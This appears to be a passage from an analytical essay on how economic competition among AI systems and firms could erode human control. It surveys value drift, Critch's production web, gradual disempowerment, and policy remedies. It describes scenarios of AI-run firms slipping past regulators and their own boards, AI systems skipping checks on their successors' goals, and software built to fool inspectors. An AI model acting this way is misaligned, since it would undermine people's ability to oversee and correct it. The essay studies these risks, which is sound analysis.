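Some aims may also be easier to promote to investors or voters, and these would gain supporters whether or not they are better. In El and Zou's experiments, training for an audience's approval often made messages less truthful, which suggests that telling the truth can be a slight disadvantage when competing for support.

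Developers save time if they ignore value drift, the gradual change of an agent's values as it learns or builds successors. Suppose two developers each need a year to build a successor to their AI, and one of them spends another three months checking that each successor shares its predecessor's aims. After five years, the careless developer has built five successors and the careful one four. If each successor doubles what its developer can do, the careless developer is now twice as capable as the careful one. Its latest AI may no longer share the first one's aims, but that doesn't slow the developer down.

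In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that even if people and AI systems had the same options, people would still make mistakes, and an AI that defers to its user's immediate wishes would repeat them. People also can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano answered that the wish could be broad, such as to make money and stay in control of the company, with the AI working out the details. That would narrow the gap in skill, but the user would have to trust plans that no person could understand. Christiano also worried that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

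### Losing because you have something to lose

*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* uses a small game to show that an agent can have every option its rival has and still do worse. Player A can press a button that ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. A can also surrender, which lets B win, or pass the button to B, who then has the same choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

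Both players value their own victory at 3 and a joint loss at 0. A also values B's victory at 2, but B places no value on A's. If B gets the button, B will press it, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 that B expects from passing. A's options are therefore worth:

| A's choice | What happens | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins 60% of the time | 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses and wins 60% of the time | 1.2 |
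| Surrender | B wins | 2 |

A surrenders, and B wins without pressing anything. If B also valued A's victory at 2, B would expect 2.5 from passing. Both players would then pass, and A would expect 2.5 as well.

Strategy-stealing arguments normally assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. That assumption fails when both sides can lose, which could happen in business even without a catastrophe. If a price war might bankrupt two firms, for example, and only one of them cares how that would affect their town, that firm has more reason to give way.

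### Work without anyone to enjoy it

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described where such disadvantages might lead. He imagined emulated people who save effort by renting mental abilities from specialists, first a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and finally one that makes their decisions. Emulations that prefer to do their own thinking become rarer because they are less efficient. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

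In another scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work. Friendship, games, art and parenthood once helped people survive and have children. Bostrom sees no guarantee that these things will keep helping whoever does the work.

Play and art could survive as signals. A large tail is a burden, so only a healthy peacock can grow one, and a mind might similarly show its quality by writing poetry. Bostrom doubts that signaling would be enough to preserve these activities. Many such displays evolved to attract mates, which software doesn't need to do, and an auditor could inspect a program's abilities using fewer resources than the program would need to demonstrate them in verse. Wasteful signals also aren't always worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs, for example, competed for status by publicly destroying large amounts of property.

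There is better reason to hope that consciousness would survive competition. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, competition can't remove consciousness without removing useful abilities. Nobody knows whether all such minds are conscious, and even if they are, a conscious workforce might still be miserable.

Bostrom also distinguishes two ways in which agents that care about more than growth could be outcompeted. They could lose their resources and die out, or they could keep everything they have while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Bostrom regards both as disasters, because someone could have used the rest of the wealth for something worthwhile. That judgement depends on how much weight one gives to lost opportunities. In a world without catastrophe, a shrinking share is the likelier outcome, and many people might not notice it while their own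 incomes were rising.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario that starts with companies buying ordinary business software, an AI assistant that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their work, and firms that are slow to automate fall behind. Highly automated firms deal faster with each other than with other firms, so those in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly among themselves. Eventually this "production web" can run without supplies from firms outside it.

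In Critch's story, people benefit at first because goods become very cheap. But the low prices make it hard to bring a legal case against the firms, since competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off. The firms start to use digital currencies that regulators can't trace. Even their boards can't tell whether the firms serve people or only keep them satisfied. The full story ends with the firms using up resources that people need to live, so a scenario without catastrophe would have to stop before that point.

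Critch tells the story several times with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers do, or banks automating instead of being bypassed. In one version, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and grow faster, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. The outcome is the same each time because the pressure to produce more doesn't depend on any particular firm. Giving one firm's AI better values would change little because another firm would take its place. Critch thinks people need to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align the AI systems.

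One reader objected that the story treats firms as far more efficient than they are. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation. The firm data support this objection, since more productive firms don't grow much faster than their rivals. That makes a rapid shift less likely, though automated firms could still end up trading mostly with each other if competitive pressure lasted long enough.

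### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from firms to governments and culture. It argues that these institutions serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the institutions depend on people's work. A country that neglects its population therefore can't prosper for long. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

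AI could weaken the influence people have as workers, consumers and citizens. A strike achieves nothing if the firm can run without the strikers, and a boycott achieves little if most of the firm's customers are other firms. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. All of this could happen even if no AI system sought power and each did exactly what its owner asked.

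Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI's advantage in the labour market comes from more than skill. Firms that employ people face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which have few equivalents for AI. And if students expect AI to do accountants' work soon, fewer of them train as accountants, which gives firms even more reason to buy AI.

People could keep their influence by owning the firms. How well this works depends on how much of the profit reaches them.

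| Wages as a share of output | Share of profits that people receive | People's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% |

When wages are 60% of output, people have most of the income whatever happens to profits. When wages are 10%, people's income depends almost entirely on how much of the profits they receive. If they always receive half of the profits, and output triples as wages fall, they have about twice as much to spend as before, although their share of output has dropped from 80% to 55%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the bottom row, people may still own every firm on paper, but the managers reinvest nearly all the profits. Ownership then protects only those who own something, and only if they can replace the managers or make them pay out.

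Political power is another safeguard, because voters could tax AI firms and share the revenue even if they had no jobs and owned no shares. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This problem is serious but not decisive. Norway has remained democratic while its government earned a great deal from oil, though it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. The comparison suggests that people should settle their rights to AI income while governments and firms still need their work.

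Loyal AI advisers could also help by warning people what was happening and negotiating for them. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its designer's intentions isn't enough. The mining firms show why, since an adviser can explain a race to a client who would still lose too much by leaving it. But good advisers would make agreements easier to reach, so alignment would help more than that conclusion suggests.

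### Why fixed goals do not stop selection

Some writers expect competition to stop shaping AI systems' values once the systems can preserve their goals exactly. Software doesn't age, an owner can restore it from a backup, and error correction can prevent accidental changes. The systems' original values would then last indefinitely.

Even if every AI system keeps its goals, the mix of goals across firms can still change, because firms whose AI has some goals can grow faster than firms whose AI has others. Exact copying removes the term for change within firms from the Price equation, so no such change weakens the effect of selection between firms.

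Fixed goals would end selection on values only if the goals had no effect on growth or the system had no rivals. A patient planner might meet the first condition by putting off spending resources on its values. But it also has to make sure that its later versions and copies still share those values, which takes effort. An agent that has no preference about which successors thrive can skip these checks and experiment more freely.

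Selection would favour systems that do some checking of their successors, because successors that were nothing like the original wouldn't inherit whatever had made it successful. The most competitive amount of checking falls between none and the maximum, and is probably lower where there are unclaimed resources to seize. For example, a firm entering a new industry gains more from speed than one defending its share of an old industry.

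An AI that wants its successors to keep its goals has to spend resources checking them, so the systems that win a long competition may be those whose goals have drifted. This is bad news for any plan in which an AI competes on people's behalf for a very long time and then hands over its winnings. It is also somewhat reassuring, because an AI devoted only to making paperclips would have to check its successors just as carefully, and competition would work against it too.

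### Changing what competition rewards

If values that use up resources lose under the existing rules, people can try to change the rules. Bostrom considered preventing growth-maximising agents from appearing, but rejected this as a complete solution. Some people already want to maximise growth, and the same preference can arise through learning or from unexpected combinations of software. Preventing every such case might require a society that allowed no experiments.

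A more practical method is to tax the activities that crowd out what people value and subsidise the activities they want to keep. Suppose firms that spend money on what people value grow by 3% a year and firms that don't grow by 5%. Each year the government takes 1% of the faster-growing firms' capital and divides it among the slower-growing firms in proportion to their size. When each group has half of the capital, both grow by 4%. If the faster-growing firms gain a larger share, the tax raises more revenue and the subsidy is spread over less capital, so the slower-growing firms catch up. With a tax of 0.4%, the faster-growing firms would settle at 80% of the capital.

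Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on people's own spending to protect these values. Agents that care only about growth might steal from the rest or lobby for unfair laws. The spenders' values could drift over generations. Finally, everyone who wants a humane future would prefer somebody else to pay for it.

A single country may not be able to keep up such a policy. In the example, the country grows by 4% a year, while a neighbour with no tax and only the faster-growing type of firm grows by 5%. If they start with equal capital, the taxing country has about 28% of their combined capital after a century. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control this kind of evolution permanently. The argument is sound if the disadvantage never ends. But a country that still has 28% of the capital after a century has protected a great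 deal for a long time, and it could negotiate with its neighbour in the meantime.

### Three ways to escape the pressure

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi warns of an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is farming, which spread across the world without anyone deciding that it should. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

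Assadi finds three conditions that could prevent such a future.

A world government could ban practices that help those who adopt them but harm everyone in the long run. It might form gradually out of international bodies, or one country might conquer the rest after AI made its economy grow much faster than theirs. It would also have to last, because a world state that broke up after a million years would have governed for only a small part of the time the Earth has left.

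Strong coordination could achieve the same without a single government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved to the next one each day, and enforced the scheme themselves. Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke an agreement. AI systems might make such agreements easier by showing each other their code, but Assadi warns against relying on this. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for inspecting nuclear weapons that looked correct but was designed to give false results. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a genuine weapon.

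The remaining condition is a strong advantage for defence, which would let a group ignore its rivals without losing what it has. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. The nearest business equivalent is a foundation-owned company with loyal customers, which can afford to pursue aims that cost money. But this protection lasts only until a competitor offers those customers something much better.

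If an evolutionary future is certain without any of the three, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance should put the probability at 12.5% or more. Someone who rates all three equally likely would have to put each at about 79% to get this lower bound below 1%. The actual probability could be higher than the bound, because a world government might choose not to restrain competition. The formula leaves out extinction and an AI takeover, which the assumption of no catastrophe already excludes.

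Competition may seem weak now for temporary reasons. Most people in rich countries live far above subsistence, so they can be inefficient and still get by. Technology also changes too quickly for any set of practices to become dominant before conditions change again. Assadi expects selection to become stronger if technological progress eventually slows. Winter's objection to Friedman would also be weaker under those more stable conditions.

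### A proposal to slow the leading developers

AI companies are now asking governments to limit competition between them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported.

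In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for the leading AI developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

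If the law makes both developers wait three months, the one that checks successors more carefully can use that time for checks without falling behind. The law would not directly protect values that cost money after a model is on sale. Customers would still choose whichever agents suited them, and firms would still copy the most profitable ones.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The objection has some merit, because large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than newcomers can. Applying the rules only to models above a certain size would reduce this problem. If the rules left only two or three developers, buyers would have fewer alternatives, and the remaining developers would have more to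 gain from hurting each other.

A national law also has the same weakness as the one-country tax. If Chinese developers didn't wait, a 90-day delay could use up most of the best closed models' roughly three-month lead over Moonshot's. The employees asked in their letter for an international effort, which comes closer to Assadi's strong coordination, but such an effort would need a way to verify that every developer was waiting.

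### The price of concentrated power

Giving someone the power to stop competition is the most reliable way to restrain it, but that power may be worse than the competition. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could become a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state might be unusually stable, because it could stagnate without falling behind other countries and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with.

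Competition also exposes mistakes, because people can see when another country's rules for AI work better than their own. A single set of rules for everyone would allow no such comparison, and Hanson has suggested that a world government would decay over time for lack of rivals. Selection would continue under such a government, because its agencies and AI systems would still compete for budgets and computing power. If the government kept the ones that reported the best results, it could end up selecting for skill at writing reports.

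Bostrom replies that a singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or a moral code that enough people follow and enforce, rather than a dictatorship. It could also leave most of life alone. These versions are much more attractive, but nobody knows how to ensure that we get one of them.

Assadi adds that efforts to prevent an evolutionary future may achieve little. If competition drives history as strongly as the argument assumes, plans to restrain competition, like other deliberate plans, have less influence, so the people who most fear this future should also be the most doubtful that they can prevent it.

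Narrower limits carry less risk than a world government. A tax on one activity, liability for harm to outsiders, or a treaty on testing can protect a particular value without giving anyone control of everything else, and people can repeal it if it fails. Such measures are rarely permanent, and each leaves some competitors uncovered. They still suit a world without catastrophe better, because a disadvantage of about a percentage point a year takes decades to do most of its damage, which leaves time to correct a bad rule.
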